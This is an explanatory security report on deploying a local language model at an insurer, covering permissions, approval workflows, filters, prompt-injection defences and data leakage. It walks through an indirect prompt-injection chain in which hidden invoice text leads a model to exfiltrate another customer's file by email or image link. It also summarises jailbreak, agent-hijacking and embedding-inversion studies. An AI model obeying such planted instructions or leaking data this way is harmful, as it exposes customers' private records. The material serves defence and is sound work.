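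A model that refuses fewer requests after fine-tuning can be partly repaired. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a clinical assistant, its refusal rate fell from 87 to 57.5 per cent. They then adjusted its weights, which took about four seconds and raised the rate to 72 per cent without reducing medical accuracy. In a separate run, a stronger adjustment cut refusals to 13.5 per cent and ruined the model's medical answers, so a repaired model needs the full test again.

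### The Kimi K3 test

Refusals matter more as models become more capable. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) jointly tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network. The network had about 20 machines in four segments, and the attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the steps ran from exploring the network and stealing passwords to copying data out, and the later ones were harder. The model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

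| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Leading closed US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It succeeded once in ten attempts, which shows that it can complete the attack, but this result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent.

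The simulated network was also an easy target. It had a path for the attack built in on purpose, it had no defenders or security software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The result supports the agencies' conclusion that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own when someone directs it to. It doesn't show how well the model would perform against a network where people watch the alarms and shut out intruders.

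An employee is already on the network, which an outside attacker would first have to get into. The insurer's own model has about a hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3 and would probably get much less far in an attack, so forged letters and prying into files are more likely problems for now. But the UK AI Security Institute found that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones in cyber tests had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. The insurer should have its permissions in place before it installs a more capable model.

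### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control gives people permissions based on their jobs. At an insurer, a new claims handler gets the role "claims handler" and can send requests to the model. If she moves to a job that doesn't need the model, she loses the role. An auditor can check a short list of roles in minutes, but roles are too coarse for some rules. For example, it is hard to use roles to let a handler email only the customers whose claims she is working on. With roles alone, the insurer would need 180 roles to cover every combination of 12 offices, five products and three levels of seniority.

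Attribute-based access control evaluates each request separately, based on facts about the person, the data, the action and the circumstances. A rule might allow an email about a claim only if the claim belongs to the handler, the address matches the customer's file and the handler is using a company laptop. This is more precise, but it fails if the underlying records are wrong or out of date. It is also harder to work out who can do what.

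A model with tools needs this precision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies, gives the example of an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clear the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider has no right to delete them. In the insurer's case, the email tool must check the rights of the employee who made the request every time, because the guidance warns that an attacker can exploit a permission checked only once, at startup.

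The insurer should use roles for the few people who change the model and attributes for tool calls and customer files. (The section on data explains how document search can follow the same rules.)

### The insurer's permission table

| Permission | Who has it | Who approves | What one person could do without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | Staff who have read the use policy | Their manager, once | Get help with fraud or look up private files |
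| Change the system prompt | The claims department's application owner | Compliance, for every change | Make the model discourage valid claims |
| Load weights | Two platform engineers | The security officer, for every model | Install a model without refusals |
| Fine-tune | The data team, on a separate machine | The owner of the training data and the security officer, for every run | Weaken refusals or train private data into the model |
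| Read logs | Two security analysts | The data protection officer, for every investigation | Read customers' diagnoses and colleagues' questions |
| Grant tools | The platform engineers | The owner of the system that the tool reaches, for every tool | Let the model send, change or delete records |

The data team can train a model but can't put it into production, and the platform engineers can load a model but can't approve it. In a small IT department, one person may need several permissions, but nobody should approve their own request. On tool access, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to first assess how much autonomy a system needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

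The same agency earlier advised organisations to decide before deployment who owns the system, approves access, monitors behaviour, reviews incidents and can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The insurer should let any engineer on duty stop the model without asking anyone, because an unnecessary hour without the model does much less harm than an hour of emails to the wrong customers.

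### Two-person approval

Approval by email is easy to skip, so the server should enforce it:

1. An engineer submits the change with a reason. For a system prompt, the change is a few lines of text. For weights, it is the list of hashes from the intake record.
2. An automatic test runs the same requests through the old and new versions, including the harmful ones.
3. The approver, who works in another team, reads the change and the test results and signs them with their own key.
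4. The production server checks both people's signatures and the hashes, and rejects anything that doesn't match.

The same procedure should cover the chat template, filters, usage limits and tool permissions, since changing any of these can undo the protection. In an emergency, one person may restore an earlier approved version but may not load a new one.

The approver can read a new system prompt but has only test results to judge new weights by, so approval of weights is only as reliable as the tests. Two people who collude can still get a bad change through, and an administrator with full control of the server can turn off the approval check. The insurer should therefore keep the signing keys away from that administrator and use another machine to compare the running files with the approved hashes. Approvers also get into the habit of signing everything. Submitting a deliberately faulty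 change every few months tests whether they still review changes before signing.

### Filters, limits and a use policy

An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The filter is often a smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden categories. It belongs at the gateway, where fine-tuning the main model doesn't affect it. Fine-tuning the filter could weaken it too, so the insurer would have to retest it.

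Filters differ widely in quality. *FinGuard* (2026) compares several by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On users' requests from eight general benchmarks, specialised safety filters scored between 71.7 and 86.8 out of 100, and an ordinary eight-billion-weight model beat two of them with 79.2. The FinGuard filter, trained on financial rules, scored 81.0 on these benchmarks but 96.3 on data-security and IT violations in finance, where a general model with 397 billion weights scored 77.7. The insurer should therefore test candidate filters on its own requests, including ordinary claims about overdoses, assaults and sexual health, which a general filter may wrongly flag.

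Per-user limits catch misuse that looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. The average employee sends about eight requests a day, so a daily cap of 100 requests and 200,000 tokens would rarely affect anyone. Under that cap, one user would need 500 days to use the 100 million tokens allowed for one Kimi K3 attempt. A separate cap on how many customers' files a person can open through the model makes mass snooping harder. Overnight batch jobs need their own keys and limits, or someone will raise everyone's cap to accommodate them.

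The use policy should fit on two pages. It should list the permitted tasks, forbid fraud, private searches and attempts to get around the controls, and require a person to check every letter before it goes out. Employees also need to know what the insurer logs, who can read the logs, how to report a mistake and how to request an exception. A policy won't stop a determined fraudster, but a well-meaning data team can learn from it that fine-tuning needs approval, and it gives the insurer clear grounds for acting against deliberate misuse.

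### False alarms and staff who go elsewhere

Suppose five of the 5,000 daily requests are misuse. A filter that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others produces four or five correct alarms a day and about 100 false ones. Checking them all at three minutes each takes the insurer more than five hours. A less sensitive setting that catches 60 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of other requests produces three correct alarms and ten false ones. Checking those takes about 40 minutes, but two cases of misuse a day get through.

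Blocking a request can also expose customer data, because an employee with a deadline may paste the customer's letter into a public chatbot instead. If one in ten of the 100 wrongly blocked requests ended up there, ten letters a day would leave the insurer's network, about twice the number of misuse cases the filter stopped. For most categories, the insurer should therefore show a warning and log the request, and block only clear fraud and forbidden tool calls. The warning should give the reason and name someone who can grant an exception the same day. If network logs record more traffic to outside AI services after a change to the filter, the new setting is probably too strict.

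Some users object that heavy controls defeat the purpose of hosting a model locally. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models slow down security teams during an incident, and the investigators who switched to a local model in July 2026 had this problem. The insurer can avoid it without loosening the rules for everyone by giving its security analysts eight-hour access to a less restricted model on an isolated machine with no customer data or email tool.

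Most of the permissions in the table affect perhaps a dozen people. A claims handler would notice only the filter, the limits and the occasional refused tool call. Vonk values local models partly because nobody can quietly change them. That is true only if changes require approval, because otherwise an administrator can alter a local model as quietly as a provider could alter a hosted one.

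## Limiting what a manipulated prompt can do

The permission table covers employees, but a customer without a key or role can also give the model instructions by putting them in a letter that the model reads.

### Why a model follows instructions in a document

SQL injection, the attack used on the LiteLLM gateway, also passes off data as a command. Programs can reliably prevent it by setting the database command first and sending the user's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't work for language models because ordinary language lacks the formal grammar that shows software where an SQL command ends and data begins. The letter reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the system prompt, and, as Willison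 (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

A hostile user types the manipulation into the chat window. At the insurer, this user is an employee whom the gateway can identify, and who usually wants an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Researchers call this kind of manipulation a jailbreak.

In indirect prompt injection, an employee unknowingly gives the model a hostile document from an outsider, and the model then acts for the outsider with the employee's rights. Trained refusals offer little protection, because sending an email or opening a file is a normal action. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of AI agents on 40 tasks, 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded on average, and no model refused in more than 1 per cent of cases. Criminals are already developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals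 Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

### From a claim attachment to an outside server

Suppose someone files a small insurance claim and attaches a physiotherapist's invoice. The invoice contains a paragraph of white text on a white background, which a claims handler can't see but software can read.

1. The insurer's software extracts all the text from the invoice and adds it to the document index.
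2. A week later, a handler asks the model about physiotherapy claims. The search finds the invoice, and the hidden paragraph becomes part of the model's input.
3. The paragraph tells the model to look up another customer's file and pass on the contents. If the model complies, it searches with the handler's rights.
4. The model calls the email tool and enters an address from the hidden paragraph. Alternatively, it adds an image to its answer, with a web address that belongs to the attacker and has the customer's details attached. The handler's chat window requests the image and so delivers the details to the attacker's server.

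The image route works without a click, and the handler may notice only a missing picture. The request comes from the handler's computer, so the outbound rules on the inference server don't stop it.

Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The insurer's model has all three, and removing any one would stop this attack.

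Running the model locally removes none of these risks. *Local models do not stop data exfiltration*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a flaw of this kind in Ollama's chat window. The window displayed HTML from the model's answers, and HTML can trigger requests to outside servers. PromptArmor points out that the same thing would have happened with a model in any data centre, because the fault was in the software that handled the answer.

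PromptArmor lists 20 flaws it found in AI products, none of which depended on where the model ran. Nine involved a display that loaded outside content or disguised a link, and ten involved weak human approval (one product had both faults). PromptArmor selected these cases and sells monitoring for such risks, so the list doesn't show how common each fault is. An organisation's own settings may not stop such attacks. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how internal tickets and documents reached an attacker's server without a click, despite organisation-wide controls on web search.

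### What the hijacking tests found

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It gave agents ordinary tasks during which they encountered malicious instructions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In one task, DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

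That comparison doesn't separate the effect of open weights from the effect of DeepSeek's training. CAISI's July 2026 test of GLM-5.2 shows that an open-weight model can do much better. CAISI hid 31 attack texts from public sources in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, task and hiding place, it chose the text that worked best on one set of scenarios and tested it on another. None of the chosen texts hijacked GLM-5.2 in the second set.

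CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, testing one candidate at a time. These attacks did hijack GLM-5.2. It withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones, which had their providers' filters switched on. The search covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model.

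CAISI doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that developers can train a model against published attacks. The model learns to resist familiar wordings without learning to separate instructions from data, so attackers can still succeed with wordings tailored to it. An earlier experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* had a similar result. The strongest existing attack on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while the strongest new attack, developed for that model, succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for.

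An attacker who knows which open-weight model the insurer uses can also download it and practise on it as often as they like without any provider noticing. If the insurer tests only with public attack texts, a good result is weak evidence that its system would withstand such an attacker.

### What the Cisco and Quesma studies add

Cisco's study of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), mostly tested how the models responded to hostile users. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also ran 499 conversations, usually of five to ten turns, in which another model adapted its requests to the answers.

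| Model | Attack success rate, single prompt | Attack success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, the rate rose from 13.1 per cent for single prompts to 64.2 per cent for conversations. The insurer should therefore test for misuse with whole conversations, since testing with single prompts could make a model look several times safer than it is. The exact rates are less certain, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, both conducted the attacks and judged the answers.

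Newer open-weight models can be more resistant. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a model from November 2026, refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests in the developer's own test. About half of the test conversations used adversarial tactics. Beam also failed to answer 18.5 per cent of the harmless requests.

The software company Quesma claims that local models are especially easy to trick. In *The security paradox of local LLMs*, Migdal (2025) asked the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for ordinary program code, with a harmful feature disguised as something innocent. The model included the feature in 95 of 100 attempts with the best prompt, and in 86 per cent of 800 attempts with variants of it. Another attack, which tried to make the model write code that would immediately download and run an attacker's program, worked 43.5 per cent of the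 time.

The experiment covers one small model and two kinds of coding request. It puts the harmful instruction directly into the request, so it doesn't measure how often the model would obey the same instruction in a document. There is little evidence that frontier models are safer. Migdal made only a few spot checks on GPT-5, which resisted the first attack but was sometimes vulnerable to the second.

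In a discussion of *The security paradox of local LLMs* (2025), Willison objected that a model's size matters little for security. He argued that a determined attacker can trick any model, so the protection has to work even when the model obeys the attacker. He is right about permissions, and the insurer should not give a model a dangerous tool just because the model did well in a test. But the choice of model still affects how often the other defences have to stop an attack.

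### How attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 300 attempts it is 95 per cent. A single letter may account for many of these attempts, because the insurer's search may give the model the same hidden paragraph in answer to different questions.

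Real attempts aren't fully independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which the attack success rate was 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63.0 per cent after 100. The formula for independent attempts would give 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The difference is probably because some scenarios are easy for the attacker and others almost impossible, so repeating an attack helps mainly with the ones in between. CAISI found a similar pattern when it repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, whereas independent attempts would have brought it close to 100.

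The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger from repeated attempts of the same kind, but it can understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure.

The largest body of evidence comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

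The open-weight models were generally less robust, but Gemini, the least robust of all, is a closed model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not consistently more robust, so the insurer can't infer robustness from a high benchmark score. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which model the insurer uses may therefore succeed with an attack developed on a more robust one.

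The competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Someone writing to an insurer would know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for a single turn.

### What each defence guarantees

A defence can make an attack less likely, or it can make a particular result impossible as long as the software works correctly.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
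|---|---|---|
| More robust model | Nothing, but fewer attacks succeed | Attacks adapted to the model |
| Input filter | Nothing, but it catches some attacks | Wordings that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Marking outside text as data | Nothing, but the model may ignore more attacks | Attacks that persuade the model to disregard the markings |
| Narrow tool permissions | The model can't take an action that the rules forbid | Harmful use of permitted actions |
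| Human approval | No action without a person's consent | An approver who is careless or misled |
| Plain-text output and blocked outside content | Displaying an answer doesn't contact an outside server | Links that a person opens, and other tools |
| Control of data flow | Outside text can't determine a protected action or recipient | Wrong labels, indirect leaks and false statements |

Filters often look more effective in tests than they are. Narisetty and colleagues report that another team attacked 12 published defences, most of which had been credited with keeping attackers' success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Methods that mark or frame outside text failed more than 95 per cent of the time.

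Filters reduce the number of attacks that reach a model, but the attacks they miss can be about as effective as the ones they catch. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two small models with two production filters. The attacks that the filters missed succeeded 39 to 44 per cent of the time, and the ones they caught would have succeeded 37 to 46 per cent of the time.

Requiring human approval does not guarantee that anyone reads the email before approving it. Suppose the insurer's handlers send 400 emails through the tool every working day, and one a month is malicious. An approver then sees about 8,000 harmless emails for each harmful one, and will probably stop reading closely. A hijacked model can also write a reassuring summary. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model's final answer gave no sign of it. The approver therefore needs to see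 the real recipient and the full text.

Showing output as plain text takes little work and closes the image route completely, if the insurer applies it to every program that displays the model's answers. In one of PromptArmor's cases, a log viewer loaded an image when somebody looked at old conversations. The insurer can also set a content security policy, which limits which servers a page may contact. This protects the handler if a programming error lets some HTML through.

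### Designs that control where data can go

In the dual-model pattern, one model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads outside text. A second model reads that text and can only return a result. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) explains that this keeps an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, but not from influencing the data in them. Designs such as CaMeL therefore also label each piece of data with its origin, and software checks the labels before a tool runs.

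For the physiotherapy question, the planning model would receive only the handler's request. It would plan to open the claim, get the customer's address from the file, get a reply from the drafting model and email that reply to the customer. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction, the drafting model may follow it, but it can only return a bad draft because it has no email tool and cannot open other files.

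CaMeL's developers report that it completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, and that no attack of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded. The undefended agent completed 84 per cent. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens, and operators have to rebuild their agents around its design.

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks the name and contents of every tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on their own server with a small open-weight model. Across three simulated applications, attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. An attack designed to get around the rules succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time.

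With Progent, the agent also completed fewer of its tasks (27.1 per cent, down from 45.2 per cent) and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers, who sell agent security tools, tried only one kind of adapted attack and warn that a stronger one might succeed. Their attack may also have worked less well because disguising the harmful instruction made it less forceful.

An agent is useful partly because outside text can influence it. If the agent were completely separated from that text, a customer's letter couldn't affect the reply, and the agent would be pointless. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a more practical standard, which compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and controls but never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure by this standard if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one wouldn't.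 For example, an email about a customer's claim passes if the task required it, but fails if a hidden instruction added another customer's diagnosis.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. These designs usually label whatever the user types as trusted, so if a handler pastes a customer's letter into the chat window, the letter is treated as a trusted instruction. The insurer should provide an upload button that marks the text as coming from outside. Labels must also last beyond one request, because the agent might save a hidden instruction in its notes and read it days later. *SPA* (2026) carries the labels from one request to the next and fixes the whole plan before any tool runs, but its tests again show a trade-off between security and usefulness.

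### The insurer's email tool

The insurer's tool only answers customers' questions about their claims, so it doesn't need an agent that plans freely. Ordinary software can fix the order of the steps, and the insurer can write the rules by hand. This gives the tool much of the protection of the designs above at a lower cost.

1. **Recipient.** The model supplies a claim number, and the software takes the address from the customer's file. Hidden text therefore can't supply an address. The model has no permission to change addresses in the file.
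2. **Data.** While the model drafts a reply, it can read only that claim and the general policy documents. Even if an attacker hijacks it, it has no other customer's data to send. (The section on data covers the document permissions behind this rule.)
3. **Content.** The email is plain text without attachments. Amounts, decisions and bank details come from the claims system, and the software removes any link that isn't on a short approved list.
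4. **Approval.** The handler sees the recipient, the full email and the passages on which it relies, and approves one email at a time. She doesn't have to check the address for manipulation, so she can concentrate on whether the text is true.
5. **Limits.** The tool sends at most 20 emails an hour for each handler and one an hour for each claim. If the other controls fail, this limits the damage before somebody notices.

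The chat window and the log viewer also need to display only plain text and block outside content. Otherwise an attacker could ignore the email tool and use the image route.

The main drawback is that handlers can't use the tool to write to hospitals, lawyers or anyone else whose address isn't in the customer's file. If these make up 10 per cent of the 400 emails, and each takes three extra minutes, the insurer loses two hours of staff time a day. That is reasonable if it stops an attacker from choosing the recipient. Approving the remaining emails at 30 seconds each takes another three hours a day, spread across all the handlers.

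Controls on the email tool don't protect the handler from misleading answers in the chat. A hidden paragraph could cause an answer to omit a policy exclusion or include a false claim that an invoice has already passed a fraud check. The handler has to check important facts against the original document, and payment decisions should stay in the claims system, where the model can't make them.

The insurer can test these controls without collecting attack texts. An engineer sets up a copy of the system with invented customers and replaces the model with a short script that does what a fully hijacked model might do. The script requests other customers' files, supplies outside addresses, and puts images and links in its answers. If no invented data reaches an outside server or the wrong recipient, the controls work against those actions even if every attempt to manipulate the model succeeds.

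## Keeping prompts, documents and logs from leaking

The rules for the email tool stop a hijacked model from sending a customer's file to an outsider. But the insurer's own software copies that file many times in ordinary use, and even without an attacker, a copy can reach people who aren't authorised to see it.

### Where the data ends up

When a claims handler asks about a customer's knee surgery, traces of the diagnosis can end up in seven places. The table describes what usually happens if nobody has set limits.

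| Place | What it holds | Who can read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Letters, claims, policies | Staff with permission in the document system | As long as the law or the insurer's rules require |
| Document index | Embeddings, often with the text of each passage | The search software and database administrators | Until someone rebuilds the index, sometimes even after a deletion |
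| Prompts and answers | Questions, retrieved passages, replies | The handler and the server's administrators | Seconds or minutes in memory, indefinitely in the chat history |
| Caches | Intermediate calculations, sometimes whole answers | The server's administrators, and other users indirectly | Until the server needs the space or the entry expires |
| Logs | Often full prompts and answers | Anyone with access to one of the logging systems | Until someone deletes them or the disk fills up |
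| Backups | Copies of most of the above | Backup administrators | Weeks to years |
| Fine-tuned weights | Traces of the training letters | Anyone who can use the model, in part | As long as a copy of the weights exists |

Only two security analysts should be able to read the insurer's logs, but every program that handles a request may keep its own. In its instructions for connecting one of its products to Ollama, Adobe warns that request and response logs can contain prompts and personal data, and advises turning them on only while troubleshooting. If an engineer forgets to turn them off, diagnoses accumulate in an unrestricted file. The Ollama flaw CVE-2026-7482 showed that text in memory is also at risk.

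### Search results that staff may not open

The most common internal leak probably comes from the document search. The indexing software has to read all 200,000 documents, so an administrator gives it a service account (an account that belongs to a program) with access to everything. If the search uses the same account to answer questions, it returns the passages closest to the question no matter who is asking. A handler who asks about long sick leave might then see part of a colleague's personnel file, and the logs would show only a permitted read by the service account.

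In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested a permission check using three invented departments with 100 documents each. They sent 300 questions aimed at another department's documents. Without the check, 98 to 100 per cent of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage, and with it none did. The questions were designed to find forbidden documents, so ordinary questions would leak less often. The check added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds. It also withstood 90 manipulative prompts, because it removes forbidden passages before the model receives anything. Arceo and Narsing work for Red Hat and tested software that they promote.

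A language model is a poor substitute for such a check. *ARBITER* (2025) used one to decide who may see which document and reached 85 per cent accuracy. At 5,000 requests a day, that would mean about 750 wrong decisions each day, some of them leaks and some needless refusals.

Filtering a model's answers does not fully prevent leaks. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a filter that stopped a model from copying passages word for word. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts.

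The check has to work for every tool that reads documents. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that if each tool applies its own filter, one forgotten filter exposes data without causing an error. With five tools and ten database tables, developers could forget a filter in 50 places. The insurer should therefore pass the employee's identity with every search and let the database apply the rule, so no tool can send a query without the rule being applied.

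### Three ways to apply the permissions

| Method | What the search does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before or during the search | Considers only passages that the employee may open | Not every database supports it |
| Filter after the search | Finds the closest passages, then drops the forbidden ones | Loses permitted passages and can reveal hidden ones indirectly |
| Separate indexes | Searches only the indexes for the employee's role | Duplicates shared documents |

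Filtering after the search is easy to add but often leaves too few passages. Suppose the search fetches the 25 closest passages and the handler is allowed to open 2 per cent of the documents. If closeness has nothing to do with permission, the filter leaves only half a passage on average. Arceo and Narsing measured how many of the five best permitted passages remained after this kind of filtering. All of them remained when the index held 100 passages, but only 10 per cent did with 1,000 and 0.2 per cent with 50,000. The handler sees no error message, and the answer may leave out a policy exclusion.

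Hidden data can also affect how a database responds. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) showed that a PostgreSQL query takes slightly longer if it matches hidden rows, even though it returns nothing. An attacker can recover a hidden value by testing whether it lies in a certain range and halving the range each time. Sixteen such queries are enough to find a date of birth in a hundred-year range. Ranking scores in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch leak similar information. These attacks require control over the exact query, which an analyst with database access may have but a handler typing questions to a model usually lacks.

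Separate indexes keep forbidden passages out of the search entirely. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, give an example with three roles in which separate indexes take 50 per cent more storage. They recommend dividing the index for roles that are allowed to see only a small part of the data, and using a shared index with a filter for roles that are allowed to see most of it. The insurer could keep personnel and fraud files in separate indexes and put policies and claims in a shared one that filters during the search.

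### A permission change that arrives late

An index usually stores its own copy of the permissions, which can become outdated. Microsoft's documentation for a preview feature of its Azure AI Search shows how this happens with documents from SharePoint. The product is a cloud service, but an index in the insurer's own data centre could behave the same way:

1. On Monday at 10:00, an administrator removes a claims team from a folder with 300 fraud files. The files have no permissions of their own and inherit the folder's.
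2. At 22:00, the nightly update looks for changed files. It doesn't pick up the change to the folder, so the index keeps the old permissions.
3. On Tuesday at 9:00, a handler from that team asks about a claimant. The search compares her account with the old permissions and returns a passage from a fraud file, although the document system would no longer let her open it.
4. The leak continues until someone orders a full update of the permissions.

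If the administrator had changed the permissions on the files themselves, the nightly update would have detected the change, and the gap would have lasted 12 hours. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) eliminated the delay between separate stores by keeping text, embeddings and permissions in one PostgreSQL database. That doesn't help if the permissions come from another system, as the insurer's do.

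The insurer can solve this with a second check. After the filtered search, the application checks in the document system whether the employee currently has permission to open each of the five best passages. It should repeat this check when someone resumes an old conversation, because the chat history may contain passages that the employee is no longer allowed to read.

### Recovering text from embeddings

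Many indexes store each passage next to its embedding, so anyone who steals the index can read the text. Even without the passages, a thief can learn a lot about the text from the embeddings, which some operators treat as anonymous because they are only lists of numbers.

In 2023 Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, a method that can reconstruct a text from a stolen embedding. It guesses the text, computes the embedding of the guess and uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the wording. After repeated corrections, their best version recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly.

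Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried the method on newer embedding models, with 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category and at most five corrections:

| Embedding model | Health-related requests recovered exactly | General requests recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
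| GTR-base, run locally | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related texts were short requests, often with standard phrasing, not medical records. The results also don't show that local embedding models are safer, since they might rank differently under another attack. Training the attack against OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, which a determined thief could afford.

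Longer texts are harder to recover word for word, but an attacker can still recover names. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) recovered 25.5 per cent of the people's names and 46.4 per cent of the places from the embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies. They recovered almost nothing from those of 100 real intensive-care notes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a weak attack method that had not learned medical language. The insurer shouldn't rely on the low figure, since an attacker could train the method on similar notes.

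Attackers may not need access to the embedding model, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes newer methods that work without querying it. Some proposed defences are also weak. One multiplies every embedding by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that an attacker can undo this by scaling all the embeddings to the same length. The insurer should therefore give the index the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates as its source documents.

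### Letters that a fine-tuned model remembers

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to output its training texts, and the model may reproduce a text it has seen often enough. Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on this to recover triggers from poisoned training examples. Those examples all contained the same trigger, so a model probably reproduces ordinary letters much less often.

The insurer can use invented customers to measure how much its own model memorises. Before fine-tuning on its 20,000 letters, it adds 100 made-up ones, each with a random eight-digit policy number. Afterwards, an engineer gives the model the beginning of each made-up letter and lets it continue. The chance of guessing a particular number is one in 100 million, so a single correct number is strong evidence of memorisation. If the model produces none, the memorisation rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent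 by the rule of three, or 600 of the real letters. Real customers may appear in several letters, so the insurer should also include some of the invented customers more than once.

A model's weights don't carry permissions for individual documents, so anyone who may use the model can try to extract any letter in its training data, including letters they couldn't open in the document system. Someone who obtains the weights can make unlimited attempts, and Liu and colleagues describe how attackers can try to reconstruct documents from even a small adapter. The insurer should replace names, numbers and diagnoses before training and supply facts about customers through the document search, which can check permissions.

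### What response times reveal about other users

A model computes intermediate values for each token of a prompt and needs them to process every later token. Inference servers keep these values in the KV cache. If another prompt begins with the same tokens, the server reuses the stored values and starts its answer sooner. The cache normally identifies entries by their text alone, as *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains, so employees share entries without knowing it.

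An employee could exploit this by sending guessed prompts and timing the answers. A fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46570*, which covers this leak in vLLM, the attacker needs ordinary user access to the server. All 600 of the insurer's employees have that access.

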